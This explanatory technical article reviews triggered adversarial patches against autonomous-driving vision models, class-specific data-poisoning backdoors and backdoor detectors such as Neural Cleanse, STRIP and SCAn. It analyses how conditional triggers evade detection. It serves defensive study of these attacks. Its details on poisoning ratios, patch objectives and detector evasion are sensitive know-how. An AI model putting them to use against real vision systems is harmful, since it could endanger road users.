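A patch can respond to the direction of blur because blur averages the image along a line, which removes some details and keeps others. For example, blur across narrow black and white stripes turns them grey, while blur along the stripes hardly changes them. A patch can therefore contain one pattern that cancels another in the sharp image and disappears only when the blur runs in a certain direction.

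Zhu and colleagues call a blur that should activate the patch a positive trigger, and one that should not a negative trigger. A negative trigger isn't a trigger in the usual sense, since it stands for the ordinary conditions in which the patch must do nothing, including a sharp picture or the mild blur of normal driving. For a classifier, the two loss terms are

$$L_{\text{pos}}=-\log p_t,\qquad L_{\text{neg}}=-\log(1-p_t)$$

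where $p_t$ is the probability that the network assigns to the target class. The attacker calculates $L_{\text{pos}}$ on pictures with a positive trigger and $L_{\text{neg}}$ on pictures with a negative one, and minimises $L_{\text{pos}}+\lambda L_{\text{neg}}$, a version of the two-part objective used for altered images. If $p_t$ is 0.95 with the right blur and 0.01 without it, the losses are about 0.05 and 0.01, so both are close to zero.

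The negative term for classifiers lowers the target class's probability but doesn't require the network to give the right answer. Suppose the target is "traffic light" and the picture shows a dog. A network that gives "traffic light" 1%, "dog" 30% and "cat" 69% has a negative loss of only 0.01, even though it wrongly answers "cat". The success measure that Zhu and colleagues used in their simulations is stricter, because it also requires the normal answer when the patch is inactive.

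Two more terms smooth the patch, so that it survives printing, and make it resemble a chosen picture such as a cartoon character. The researchers also trained with several positive and negative triggers at once, because the exact blur from a sound attack is hard to control and the patch has to respond to a range of similar blurs.

### What the simulations measured

The researchers tested TPatch on eight classifiers trained on ImageNet, with 20 target classes relevant to driving and 10,000 test pictures. They pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch at a random place in each picture. The joint success rate averaged 85.7%. It was over 95% on the VGG networks, over 75% on the ResNet and Inception networks, and 73.8% on MobileNet.

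This test used a diagonal blur as the positive trigger and no blur as the negative trigger, so we can't tell from the 85.7% whether other kinds of blur would activate the patch. A separate test tried 18 combinations of blur strength and direction, three of which were meant to activate it.

| Strength of blur | 15° | 45° | 75° | 105° | 135° | 165° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 pixels | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
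| 9 pixels | 0% | 5% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 pixels | **54%** | **97%** | **87%** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 15 blurs that were not meant to activate the patch did so 1% of the time on average. All of these accidental activations came from two blurs with half the intended strength and a similar direction. Zhu and colleagues don't name the model used in this test, and the neighbouring test used an object detector, so the 1% may not apply to classifiers. In the neighbouring test, the blur from driving at 40 to 60 km/h never activated the patch, but five times as much blur activated it 5.2% of the time.

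Success varied widely with the target class. On Inception v3, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time when the target was "traffic light" but only 0.04% of the time when it was "trolleybus". The same classes, including "trolleybus" and "pickup", did worst on different networks, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the class itself. Zhu and colleagues don't offer a reason, but size is a plausible factor. A traffic light is compact and has a distinctive pattern that fits into a small patch, whereas a trolleybus is large and resembles several other vehicle classes in ImageNet.

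An attack can average 85.7% over 20 classes and still fail completely on a few of them. The average also understates the risk from the classes that are easiest to attack, and an attacker can choose one of those.

All these figures come from attacks with white-box access. To attack an unfamiliar network, Zhu and colleagues trained one patch on three VGG networks together and another on three ResNet networks. The VGG patch had an average joint success rate of 38% on the five classifiers it was not trained on, and the ResNet patch averaged 46%. Individual results ranged from 26% to 52%.

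### On the road

The driving tests covered object detectors, not classifiers. A small autonomous vehicle carried a phone camera towards the patch on closed roads at 5 to 15 km/h. Some patches were meant to hide a real stop sign when activated, and others to make the detector report one that wasn't there.

On the detectors they were designed for, the hiding patches scored 100% and the creating patches 86.4%. On other detectors, they scored 98.3% and 64.2%. These scores are generous because each is the success rate in the best 150 consecutive frames of a video. A typical video had about 300 frames, so an attack that worked throughout the first half and then failed would score 100%. The researchers also measured activation and harmlessness separately, so the scores are not the rates at which patches achieved both.

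In a control test with no patch on the sign, blur alone hid the sign in only 3.3% of frames by the same measure, so the patch caused most of the effect. Accidental activation averaged between 0.2% and 2.2% across different speeds and road surfaces. The attack weakened once the sound source was more than five or six metres from the camera.

The only physical evidence on classifiers comes from a small indoor test. Zhu and colleagues placed a patch beside a computer mouse and switched the sound on and off. With the sound off, three classifiers recognised the mouse, and "traffic light" was not among their top five predictions. With it on, all three predicted "traffic light" throughout the best 150 frames. This shows that the attack can work with a real camera and classifier, but a test on one object in one room doesn't show that it would work in traffic.

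In *ITPATCH*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) criticised TPatch as impractical because the sound equipment is hard to use and the patch is always visible. They drew their patch on the sign in transparent fluorescent ink, which glows under ultraviolet light. The attack succeeded 98.31% of the time in low light when used to change a sign's label or create a false sign, and at least 87.81% of the time when used to hide a sign. The ink is invisible only until the attack starts, because the glow must be visible light for a camera to record it. *FIGhost* (2025) uses the same kind of ink to activate a backdoor instead.

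### One patch with several effects

TPatch has one harmful effect, which the attacker can only turn on or off. *One Patch to Rule Them All* (Han, Ling and colleagues, 2025) introduces SwitchPatch, a fixed patch whose effect depends on the trigger. On a stop sign, for example, it might do nothing in ordinary light, make the model miss the sign under green light, and make the model mislabel it under yellow light.

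For a sign $x$, a patch $\delta$ and triggers $c_1,\dots,c_N$, the requirements are

$$f(x+\delta)=y,\qquad f(x+\delta+c_k)=y_k\quad\text{for }k=1,\dots,N$$

where $y$ is the true class and each $y_k$ is an answer the attacker wants. The plus sign before $c_k$ just means that the trigger is present. Han and colleagues add up a loss for each requirement and search for a patch that makes the total small.

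The sign-classification test used simulated blue and green light. The patch was meant to make the classifier label a stop sign "no vehicles" under blue light and "pedestrians" under green light. An attempt counted as a joint success only if the classifier gave both wrong answers and also labelled the sign correctly without coloured light. The last column, calculated from the others, gives joint successes as a share of the cases in which the patch was harmless without coloured light.

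| Classifier | Correct with patch, no coloured light | Blue light works | Green light works | Joint success | Joint success where patch was harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 95.2% | 82.1% | 80.9% | 70.9% | 74% |
| VGG-16 | 100.0% | 96.7% | 97.3% | 95.9% | 96% |
| ResNet-50 | 74.9% | 87.3% | 99.7% | 65.4% | 87% |
| ResNet-101 | 70.1% | 80.0% | 100.0% | 62.3% | 89% |
| MobileNetV2 | 78.2% | 81.8% | 83.6% | 64.1% | 82% |

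On ResNet-101, the attacker's main problem is concealment. The model mislabelled nearly 30% of the patched signs with no coloured light on them, which accounts for most of the failures. On VGG-13, the patch was usually harmless without the light, but the colours often failed to produce the intended pair of wrong labels.

Han and colleagues say that an attack with a single colour counts as a success only if the patch is also harmless without the light, but their results contradict this definition. On ResNet-101, they report a 100% success rate for green light, although the patch was harmless in only 70.1% of cases. The single-colour rates must therefore leave out that requirement. The table also omits the accuracy on signs without a patch and the effect of coloured light on those signs, so it doesn't show how many of the errors the patch itself caused.

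The 95.9% on VGG-16 is also a best case. The researchers tried 12 pairings of colours and wrong answers on that network, and joint success ranged from 29.7% to 95.9%, averaging about 52%. When they reduced both lights to a quarter of full strength, the best pairing dropped to 14.7%. Patches made for one classifier and tried on another averaged about 25% joint success.

In outdoor tests, again on object detectors, joint success was lower than in simulation, falling from 85.9% to 45.5% on YOLOv3 and from 80.3% to 36.7% on Faster R-CNN. On YOLOv5, it was 48.7% at twilight, 0.1% in the early afternoon and 3.6% at night. Sunlight washed out the coloured light in the afternoon. At night, the detector recognised the patched sign without coloured light only 7.0% of the time, so the patch was rarely harmless before the signal arrived.

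The trigger can also be an object near the patch. Han and colleagues used a frisbee or a traffic cone that did not touch the patched stop sign. This is possible because a network's output for one part of an image also depends on the surroundings. In maps of how much each pixel influenced the detector, the stop sign mattered most when there was no cone, and the cone mattered most when the attack worked.

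A nearby cone changed the stop sign's label to "building" on three networks that label every region of a picture, with success rates of 83% to 90%. The researchers also made patches that work in reverse, hiding the sign until the object appears. They tested nearby objects on detectors, region-labelling networks and networks that give a picture several labels, but not on ordinary classifiers, which give one label per picture. The approach was sensitive to the background. Patches transferred between the two similar YOLO detectors about half the time at best, and less often to a detector with a different design.

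### Why each added goal makes the patch harder to build

Let $S_k$ be the set of patches that meet goal $k$, let $S_0$ be the set that are harmless without a trigger, and let $X_\varepsilon$ be the set that look enough like the original surface. A working patch has to belong to all of them:

$$\delta\in X_\varepsilon\cap S_0\cap S_1\cap\dots\cap S_N$$

Adding a goal can only shrink the set of patches that meet every goal or leave it unchanged. For example, if one in ten of the remaining patches meets each new goal, one in 100 million patches meets eight goals. Real goals are not independent like this, so the actual fraction may differ.

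Adding goals can't raise the best achievable joint success rate. If one of eight goals is dropped, the best patch for all eight still succeeds on every picture where it succeeded before, so the best rate for seven goals must be at least as high. Han and colleagues state that the rate decreases with each added goal, which is slightly stronger than their proof allows, because the rate could stay level.

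In practice, joint success fell quickly as the number of goals grew. The researchers tested patches for object detectors on 100 pictures, pairing colours and goals at random. Joint success was 4.7% with seven goals, and the attack failed with eight. The search also took longer with each added goal.

The goals visibly compete even when there are only three. The attacker can weight each goal in the total loss, and the following results on YOLOv3 show the effect of changing these weights.

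| Split of the weight between goals 1, 2 and 3 | 90/10/0 | 50/30/20 | 20/60/20 | 20/20/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 works | 76% | 62% | 16% | 46% |
| Goal 2 works | 30% | 84% | 86% | 66% |
| Goal 3 works | 0% | 1% | 34% | 71% |

None of the four settings had a success rate above 50% for all three goals. The last is the most balanced, and its joint success rate cannot exceed about 46%, the rate for its weakest goal.

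### A minimum is not necessarily a working attack

Han and colleagues also argue mathematically that a switchable patch is feasible. They rely on the extreme value theorem, by which a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches a minimum. The total loss is continuous, and the permitted patches form such a set because no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, so at least one permitted patch has the lowest possible loss.

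The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that the patch with the lowest loss works. If $\varepsilon=0$, the only permitted patch is the unchanged surface, so the loss has its minimum there and there is no attack. The theorem also guarantees a minimum for eight goals, but the attack failed with eight goals in the researchers' own test.

A proof would need to show that the minimum loss is low enough, which the theorem does not do. With the usual loss, each requirement contributes $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the answer the attacker wants in that situation. If the unweighted total for a picture is below $\log 2\approx0.69$, so is every term. Each wanted answer then has a probability above one half and must be the network's top choice.

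The researchers add that a search that cannot find the overall minimum can still find a local one that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard set of equations for optimisation with limits. But a failed patch can satisfy those equations too, so this argument has the same gap. The experiments are much better evidence that switchable patches exist, at least for a few goals.

### Defences in the sensor, the software and the vehicle

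TPatch depends on a fault in the motion sensor, so the most direct defence is to fix that fault. Zhu and colleagues suggest using materials that block the sound, or a filter that removes signals outside the range of real movement before they reach the stabiliser. They did not test either. Everyday sounds such as music, road noise and car horns had no effect on the pictures or the sensor, even at high volume. A sensor fix would not help against SwitchPatch, because a camera that records coloured light or a traffic cone is working correctly.

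The simplest software defence is to process each picture before the model receives it. Zhu and colleagues tried JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, added noise, a median filter and denoising networks. Strong settings weakened the attack somewhat but also reduced the detector's normal performance. Han and colleagues tried smoothing, compression and random changes to the picture, and two defences within the model, including training on adversarial examples. In what they describe as simple experiments on YOLOv5, these reduced SwitchPatch's success by 0 to 23%. Yuan and colleagues report that their ink patch still succeeded at least 96.72% of the time against five common defences.

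Other defences look for the patch itself, since an ordinary patch has an abnormally strong influence on the model's answer. Zhu and colleagues tested the methods that two defences, SentiNet and PatchGuard, use to locate such regions. Both were excellent at finding ordinary patches, but neither ever marked the whole of an inactive TPatch, even though the researchers assumed that the defender knew the target class. The methods did worse on it than on a patch of random pixels.

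That result applies to someone who inspects the road before an attack. Once the blur activates TPatch, the patch behaves like an ordinary one, and Zhu and colleagues accept that similar methods could then detect it. A defender would have to run the check on every picture in every vehicle instead of sending a survey car ahead. *PAD* (2024), a method that finds and removes patches, cut the success rate of ordinary printed patches on a detector to 2.27%, which suggests how well such a check might work on an active TPatch.

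PatchGuard also offers a limited guarantee. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) explains that it uses a network in which each internal feature depends on only a small area of the picture. A patch can then corrupt only a few features, and the network limits their influence when it combines all the features. A later version, PatchGuard++, masks parts of the features and compares the resulting predictions to detect an attack. In principle, this protection doesn't depend on what is printed on the patch, so it should extend to a triggered one. But the patch must be no larger than the defence allows for, and the network must still be able to classify the same blurred or tinted scene without the patch.

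Against attacks that use light, *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) proposes inpainting, or reconstructing the disturbed parts of the sign before classifying it. Against blur, Zhu and colleagues suggest training models to tolerate it, or comparing each frame with the previous one and giving less weight to predictions from frames whose quality has suddenly dropped.

A tester can also search for the condition that triggers a patch. Zhu and colleagues designed their patch with simulated blur, so a tester can photograph the scene, blur the photograph in software in many directions and strengths, and check whether the classifier's answer repeatedly changes to the same unrelated class. The search can be fairly coarse because the patch has to respond to a range of blurs. The equivalent test for SwitchPatch is to tint the photograph different colours. Patches triggered by a nearby object are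 much harder to test for, because the tester would have to guess which object the attacker chose.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that the vehicle check its camera against other sources. Lidar, which measures distances with laser light, can confirm that an obstacle is there, and a detailed map can show whether a junction should have a stop sign. Neither check requires knowing the trigger. The researchers did not test these checks. Their experiments measured the detector's output without connecting it to a car's planning and braking, so the results don't show how often a successful patch would change what the car does.

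## Triggers that work on only one class of image

A simple backdoor works on any picture that contains its trigger. This makes the backdoor easier to find, because a tester who comes across the trigger can paste it onto unrelated pictures and see the classifier assign them all to the same class. An attacker can avoid this by tying the trigger to one source class, so that a sticker makes the classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign but has no effect on other signs.

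The best-known version comes from Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, which was presented at USENIX Security in 2021. They imagine a face-recognition system that identifies a crooked system administrator as the chief executive whenever he wears the trigger, but still correctly recognises anyone else who wears it.

### Correctly labelled pictures that carry the trigger

Adding the trigger to training images from only one class does not ensure that it will work only on that class. Tang and colleagues tested this on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They pasted a small box onto 200 training pictures from one class, about 0.5% of the training set, and labeled them as the target class. The trained network assigned 99.6% of pictures with the box from that class to the target. It also assigned 54.6% of pictures with the box across all classes to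 the target, and 98.7% of random images with the box that belonged to no class.

The network had mostly learned that the box means the target class. Every training picture with a box had the same label, so a network that ignored the sign made no extra mistakes. Adding more pictures from the same class made the spread slightly worse.

The solution is to add what Tang and colleagues call cover images, which are pictures from other classes that carry the trigger and have their correct labels. Let $\pi(x)$ be picture $x$ with the trigger added, $y$ its true class and $t$ the target class. Training then minimises

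$$\sum_{\text{clean}}L(F(x),y)+\sum_{\text{source class}}L(F(\pi(x)),t)+\sum_{\text{cover}}L(F(\pi(x)),y)$$

A network that reacts to the box regardless of the image's class keeps the second sum low but makes the third high. To keep all three sums low, it has to react to the box only in images of the source class. The conditional adversarial examples have the same two-part objective, but here the attacker applies it through the training data.

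The attack needs very few cover images. In the following results, attack images (marked source-class pictures labeled as the target class) always made up 2% of the training set.

| Cover images, share of training set | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate on source class | Marked pictures from other classes misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96.1% | 97.0% | 12.1% |
| 0.2% | 96.0% | 96.9% | 8.5% |
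| 0.5% | 96.8% | 96.3% | 5.7% |
| 1.0% | 96.5% | 98.0% | 4.7% |

A share of 0.1% is about 40 pictures. If the last column counts every kind of mistake, the 4.7% in the bottom row is barely above the network's 3.5% error on clean pictures, so the trigger has almost no effect outside its class.

The attacker has to contribute training data but doesn't need access to the training process or the weights. But someone who checked the labels by hand would find about 800 pictures of one sign labelled as another. The cover images would pass this check because their labels are correct.

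### A different trigger for each part of a class

Tang and colleagues' trigger works on every picture of the source class. *LOTUS* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2024) narrowed the condition further by dividing the source class into four parts and giving each part its own trigger, a single-colour patch at the edge or corner of the picture. Each trigger is meant to work only on its own part, and only if no other trigger is present.

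The parts can follow visible attributes, such as the species of a bird, or features that mean nothing to a person, which makes the parts harder to guess. For the second kind, the researchers ran the source-class pictures through an existing network and grouped the resulting features with k-means clustering. K-means does not reliably assign new pictures to the right group, so they trained a separate classifier with each group as its own class. To attack a new picture, the attacker runs it through this classifier and adds the matching trigger.

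Keeping each trigger to its own part is the difficult bit. With $n$ triggers, there are $2^n-2$ wrong triggers and combinations for each part, or 14 when $n$ is four and 1,022 when $n$ is ten. Training on all of them would be slow and would unbalance the data. Cheng and colleagues used only the single wrong triggers and the pairs made of the right trigger and one wrong one, always with the correct label. That is $2n-2$ cases, or six for four triggers. They compared three training methods on CIFAR-10:

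| Correctly labelled trigger pictures in training | Right trigger works | Single wrong trigger works | Wrong combination works |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Single wrong triggers | 94.2% | 19.0% | 73.9% |
| Single wrong triggers and pairs | 91.4% | 14.2% | 0.02% |

The division had no effect on the network without the extra pictures. With them, the network rejected nearly all combinations, including ones absent from its training data. Single wrong triggers are still a weakness. Cheng and colleagues report an average success rate of about 3% over all wrong triggers and combinations, but 11 of the 14 cases are combinations, which lower the average because they almost never work.

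The backdoor is also less closely tied to its class than the one by Tang and colleagues. The trigger worked on pictures from other classes 11% to 20% of the time, depending on the dataset. The attacker also needs more control, because in this threat model they train the network and hand it over finished.

### Only if the car is red

A condition can also depend on an attribute that the model has no class for. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the Pixels*, planted backdoors in segmentation models, which label every pixel of a street scene. In one attack, the model should label a car as road only if the car is red and carries the trigger, and should still label any other car as a car.

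Here the attack success rate is the share of the attacked object's pixels that the model assigns to the target class. It was 90% to 92% when the target was road and 95% to 99% when it was a person. The rate varied within these ranges with the share of poisoned training pictures that met the condition, which ran from 1% to 25%. Segmentation quality on clean scenes hardly changed.

These rates show that the attack works on red cars, but not how often it also affects marked cars of other colours. Zhang and colleagues also report accuracy on clean scenes and on the pixels outside the attack, but neither measure isolates those cars. A separate figure for them would be the most useful addition, because a trigger spread readily to other classes in the traffic-sign experiment.

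### Neural Cleanse: one small change that moves every class

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, describes the best-known method of trigger inversion. The tester needs the model and some correctly labelled pictures, but not the training data. The method assumes that it takes a large alteration to make a clean network label every picture "stop sign", but that a small trigger is enough if "stop sign" is the target of a backdoor.

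For each class $t$ in turn, the tester searches for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel:

$$x'=(1-m)\,x+m\,\Delta,\qquad \min_{m,\Delta}\;L(F(x'),t)+\lambda\,|m|$$

The size $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's values, so a mask that fully replaces 16 pixels has size 16. The search adjusts $\lambda$ to find a small mask that still moves more than 99% of the pictures to class $t$. With $N$ classes, the tester ends up with $N$ mask sizes $s_1,\dots,s_N$ and looks for one that is unusually small. The anomaly index is

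$$I_i=\frac{|s_i-\text{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}},\qquad \text{MAD}=\text{median}_j\,|s_j-\text{median}(s)|$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures spread and is hardly affected by a few extreme values. Multiplying it by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation if the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. The method marks a class as a backdoor target if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

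Suppose a model has ten classes with mask sizes 90, 95, 96, 98, 100, 100, 102, 105, 110 and 30. The median is 99. The distances from it, in order of size, are 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 4, 6, 9, 11 and 69, so the MAD is 3.5. The index of the last class is

$$\frac{69}{1.4826\times3.5}\approx13.3$$

which is far above 2. The class with a mask of 110 also exceeds the threshold, at 2.1, but the test ignores it because its mask is unusually large.

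The method worked well on the backdoors it was designed for. Wang and colleagues tested it on six backdoored models, which all had an index above 3, and on their clean counterparts, which all had an index below 2. On handwritten digits, the recovered trigger was in the same corner as the real one and had a size of 12, compared with the real trigger's 16.

A class-specific trigger does not fit the assumption, because it doesn't move every class. Take the traffic-sign backdoor with 1% cover images. If the 42 classes other than the target are equally common, the real trigger moves at most about

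$$\frac{0.98+41\times0.047}{42}\approx7\%$$

of the pictures. The search requires 99%, so it can't settle on the real trigger and has to find a large pattern that forces every class across, as it would in a clean model. If that pattern has a size of 92 in the ten-class example, the median and MAD are unchanged and the index is $7/(1.4826\times3.5)\approx1.3$. The model passes, and the harmless class with a mask of 90 looks more suspicious than the target.

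Tang and colleagues confirmed this on 1,376 backdoored traffic-sign models, with 32 versions of the trigger for each of the 43 target classes. The index exceeded 2 for the true target in 89 models (6.5%) and for 5.4% of the non-target classes, so a flagged class was hardly more likely to be the target than one picked at random.

### STRIP: a trigger that survives blending

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks each incoming picture while the model is in use, without needing the weights. It blends the picture with many randomly chosen clean ones, runs the model on each blend and measures how much the predictions vary. In one example, a clean handwritten 8 blended separately with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 gave quite different predictions. When a trigger with target 7 was added to the 8, the model predicted 7 every time.

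STRIP measures this variation by entropy. If the model gives class $i$ the probability $p_i$ for a blended picture, its entropy is $-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, and STRIP averages this over all the blends. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of one class and highest when all classes are equally likely, which with ten classes gives $\log_2 10\approx3.3$. STRIP flags a picture if its average falls below a threshold set on clean pictures. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean pictures, it missed fewer than 1% of pictures with a trigger.

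Gao and colleagues state that their main claim covers only triggers that work on any image. Blending a stop sign that carries the trigger with a random sign keeps the trigger but fades the stop sign. If the backdoor needs both the trigger and a clear stop sign, it often fails, and the classifier's predictions vary across blends as they would for a clean image.

The trigger is more likely to survive when the second picture also comes from the source class. A tester who draws 100 random pictures can expect about ten from that class on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but only two or three on GTSRB. This helps explain why STRIP did much worse on traffic signs. Even when Tang and colleagues gave it the unrealistic advantage of blending only with source-class pictures, it had to flag 54% of clean traffic signs to catch 95% of marked ones. This is apparently because blending two signs destroys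 some of the features that identify the class.

Zhang and colleagues adapted STRIP to segmentation and found that it did no better than guessing against the red-car backdoor. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random poisoned picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.49. The condition cannot be the main reason, because STRIP did about as badly against their unconditional attacks and seems to work poorly on models that label every pixel.

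### Activation clustering: poisoned pictures form a group of their own

A third detector, described in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), examines the training data. It relies on the idea that genuine and poisoned pictures get the same label for different reasons. The network finds features of the target class in the genuine pictures, but features of the source class together with the trigger in the poisoned ones.

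The tester trains the network on the suspect data and records the values in its last hidden layer for each picture. For each class, they reduce these values to a few dimensions, such as ten, and use k-means to split the pictures into two groups. As *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, k-means produces two groups even when the data is clean, so the tester still has to decide whether the split indicates poisoning.

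The silhouette score measures how clearly the pictures in a class separate into two groups. For each picture, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its group and $b$ its average distance to those in the other group. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. A picture with $a=2$ and $b=8$ scores 0.75, which suggests two distinct groups, while one with $a=4$ and $b=5$ scores only 0.2. A high average score over a class suggests that the class contains poisoned pictures.

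Tang and colleagues found that an ordinary trigger left a visible gap between genuine and poisoned images in the target class. When the training set included cover images, the two groups overlapped in a plot of their two main directions of variation. The network could no longer rely on the trigger alone, so the trigger had less influence on the features, and k-means could not cleanly separate the groups.

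Like class-specific poisoning, a very subtle trigger, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10, can close the gap this detector relies on. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports silhouette scores for models that nobody had attacked but that responded to certain patterns as if they had backdoors. The scores for sets of pictures with and without triggers overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than the sets with triggers. This was true whether the patterns worked on one class or on all of them.

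Tang and colleagues compared the detectors' false-positive rates, with each threshold low enough to catch 95% of the attacks. For Neural Cleanse and activation clustering, a false positive is a clean class that the detector flags, and for STRIP it is a clean picture.

| Detector | Traffic signs, ordinary trigger | Traffic signs, class-specific trigger | CIFAR-10, ordinary trigger | CIFAR-10, class-specific trigger |
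|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| STRIP | 1.8% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |

On traffic signs, Neural Cleanse did no better than a detector that flags 95% of everything at random, which would catch 95% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 95%. The other two could still detect the attack to some extent on CIFAR-10, but a tool that flags one clean picture in five would be hard to use.

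### Searching every pair of classes

Wang and colleagues anticipated the problem and suggested searching for a separate mask for each pair of source and target classes, using only pictures from the source class. For the right pair, the real trigger makes the classifier assign nearly all the pictures to the target class, so the search can find it.

The drawback is that the pairwise test needs $N(N-1)$ searches for $N$ classes, one for each pair, instead of $N$, one for each target. That is 90 searches for ten classes and 1,806 for 43. Wang and colleagues put the increase in computation at a factor of $N$. Their ordinary test took 5.2 hours on a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, so the pairwise version would take about 278 days on the same hardware.

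They mention that a divide-and-conquer method could reduce the extra factor to $\log N$, which would take about two days in this example, but don't describe the method. An obvious approach, testing half of the source classes together and then repeatedly halving the suspicious half, seems unlikely to work because a trigger that moves one class out of several hundred would not make either half look suspicious.

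Checking every pair of classes instead of every class also produces more false alarms. If mask sizes follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them fall more than two standard deviations below the average by chance, which is about one class out of 43 but about 41 pairs out of 1,806. Some pairs of classes are also naturally close. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* describes patterns that make models without a planted backdoor misclassify images of one class as another. A small mask for one pair is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove tampering.

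There is little evidence that pairwise search works. Wang and colleagues tried it on a single backdoor, in a model that classifies handwritten digits, and it succeeded. Cheng and colleagues later gave Neural Cleanse and three other detectors 100 clean pictures from the correct source class, so half of the pair was already known. Neural Cleanse then detected several older attacks aimed at that class. This is weaker support than it looks, because Cheng and colleagues don't mention adding cover images to those attacks, and a trigger without cover images tends to work on other classes too.

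All four detectors missed LOTUS. By the CIFAR-10 figures above, a single LOTUS trigger works on 91.4% of its own quarter of the class and 14.2% of the rest, or about

$$\frac{91.4+3\times14.2}{4}\approx33\%$$

of the source class, and combining the triggers makes them fail. Neural Cleanse again looks for a pattern that moves 99% and can't use the real one. The index was 5.3 for a model trained without the extra pictures, 2.2 with single wrong triggers added and 1.2 with pairs as well, so the detection score fell below the threshold only once the division was nearly complete.

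A tester who knew the four parts could search each one separately. Random guessing is unlikely to isolate one part. If the parts are equally large, the chance that ten random pictures all come from the same part is $(1/4)^9$, or about 1 in 262,000. Cheng and colleagues report that the attack also held up when testers tried to create their own divisions before searching. The red-car condition poses a similar problem, because a tester can list a model's classes but not every attribute that an attacker might choose.

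### Comparing the spread within each class

Tang and colleagues' own answer avoids searching for the trigger. Their detector, SCAn, looks for a class whose pictures are really a mixture of two groups. It differs from activation clustering in how it measures distance. SCAn describes the features of a picture from class $t$ as

$$r=\mu_t+\varepsilon$$

where $\mu_t$ is what the pictures in the class have in common and $\varepsilon$ is variation from things like lighting and pose. The main assumption is that this variation follows the same distribution in every class. Faces turn and signs fall into shadow in much the same way whichever person or sign it is.

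The tester first estimates the variation, written as a matrix $S_\varepsilon$, from a small set of clean pictures. Then, for each class, they fit the features once as a single group with centre $\mu_t$ and once as two groups with centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. They compare the two fits by

$$J_t=\sum_r\Big[(r-\mu_t)^TS_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_t)-(r-\mu_j)^TS_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_j)\Big]$$

where $\mu_j$ is the centre of the group to which SCAn assigns the picture. A large $J_t$ means that two groups fit much better than one. The last step is an outlier test across classes, similar to the one in Neural Cleanse, with a threshold of about 7.4.

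The term $S_\varepsilon^{-1}$ lets SCAn detect hidden groups by giving less weight to directions in which pictures of any class vary a lot. Suppose the features have two directions, with a normal spread of 10 in one and 1 in the other, and the poisoned pictures are shifted by 4 in the narrow direction. K-means would split the class along the wide direction, where most of the distance lies, and mix the poisoned pictures with the clean ones. SCAn measures each direction relative to its normal spread, so the shift counts as four standard deviations and stands out.

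SCAn did far better than the other detectors. At a threshold that caught 95% of class-specific attacks, it wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean classes on traffic signs and none on CIFAR-10. It needs only one test per class, so the number of tests grows with $N$ instead of $N^2$. It worked with clean pictures amounting to as little as 0.3% of the dataset, and it also worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean pictures in each class were contaminated.

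An attacker who knows about SCAn can plant many backdoors at once, so the true targets no longer stand out from the other classes. With 1% of the training set as clean data, SCAn began to miss some targets at eight triggers. With 18% as clean data, it could handle attacks on 21 of the 43 traffic-sign classes. Attacking more than half of the classes harmed the attack itself. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.1% and the attack success rate from 99.3% to 58.4%.

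The researchers also spent a month of computing time searching for a trigger that would lower SCAn's score, but made no meaningful progress. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because they tried only one search method and assumed the attacker could only poison data. An attacker who controls the training could optimise the features directly.

SCAn's most serious limit is that it needs poisoned images to analyze. A company that trains its own model on outside data has these images in its training set, but a customer who buys a finished model usually gets no training data, which is the situation LOTUS assumes. The customer could run SCAn on incoming images, where its false-positive rates were still low, but Tang and colleagues estimate that it needs about 50 attack images to become reliable. It would therefore miss an attacker who needs to fool the model only once.

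### Millisecond scans and the same assumption

Recent detectors for finished models are much faster. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DFBScanner, which analyses only the weights of the final layer, where a backdoor often leaves unusual weights for the target class. It takes about a millisecond per model. In tests, it detected 97.17% of more than 5,000 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean ones. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), by a largely overlapping team, introduces HTell, which feeds random numbers into a model's last layers and checks whether the answers favour one class too strongly. HTell takes about 13 milliseconds. It detected 99.03% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of clean ones. Both papers cite a time of more than eight days for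 Neural Cleanse on a model with 250 classes.

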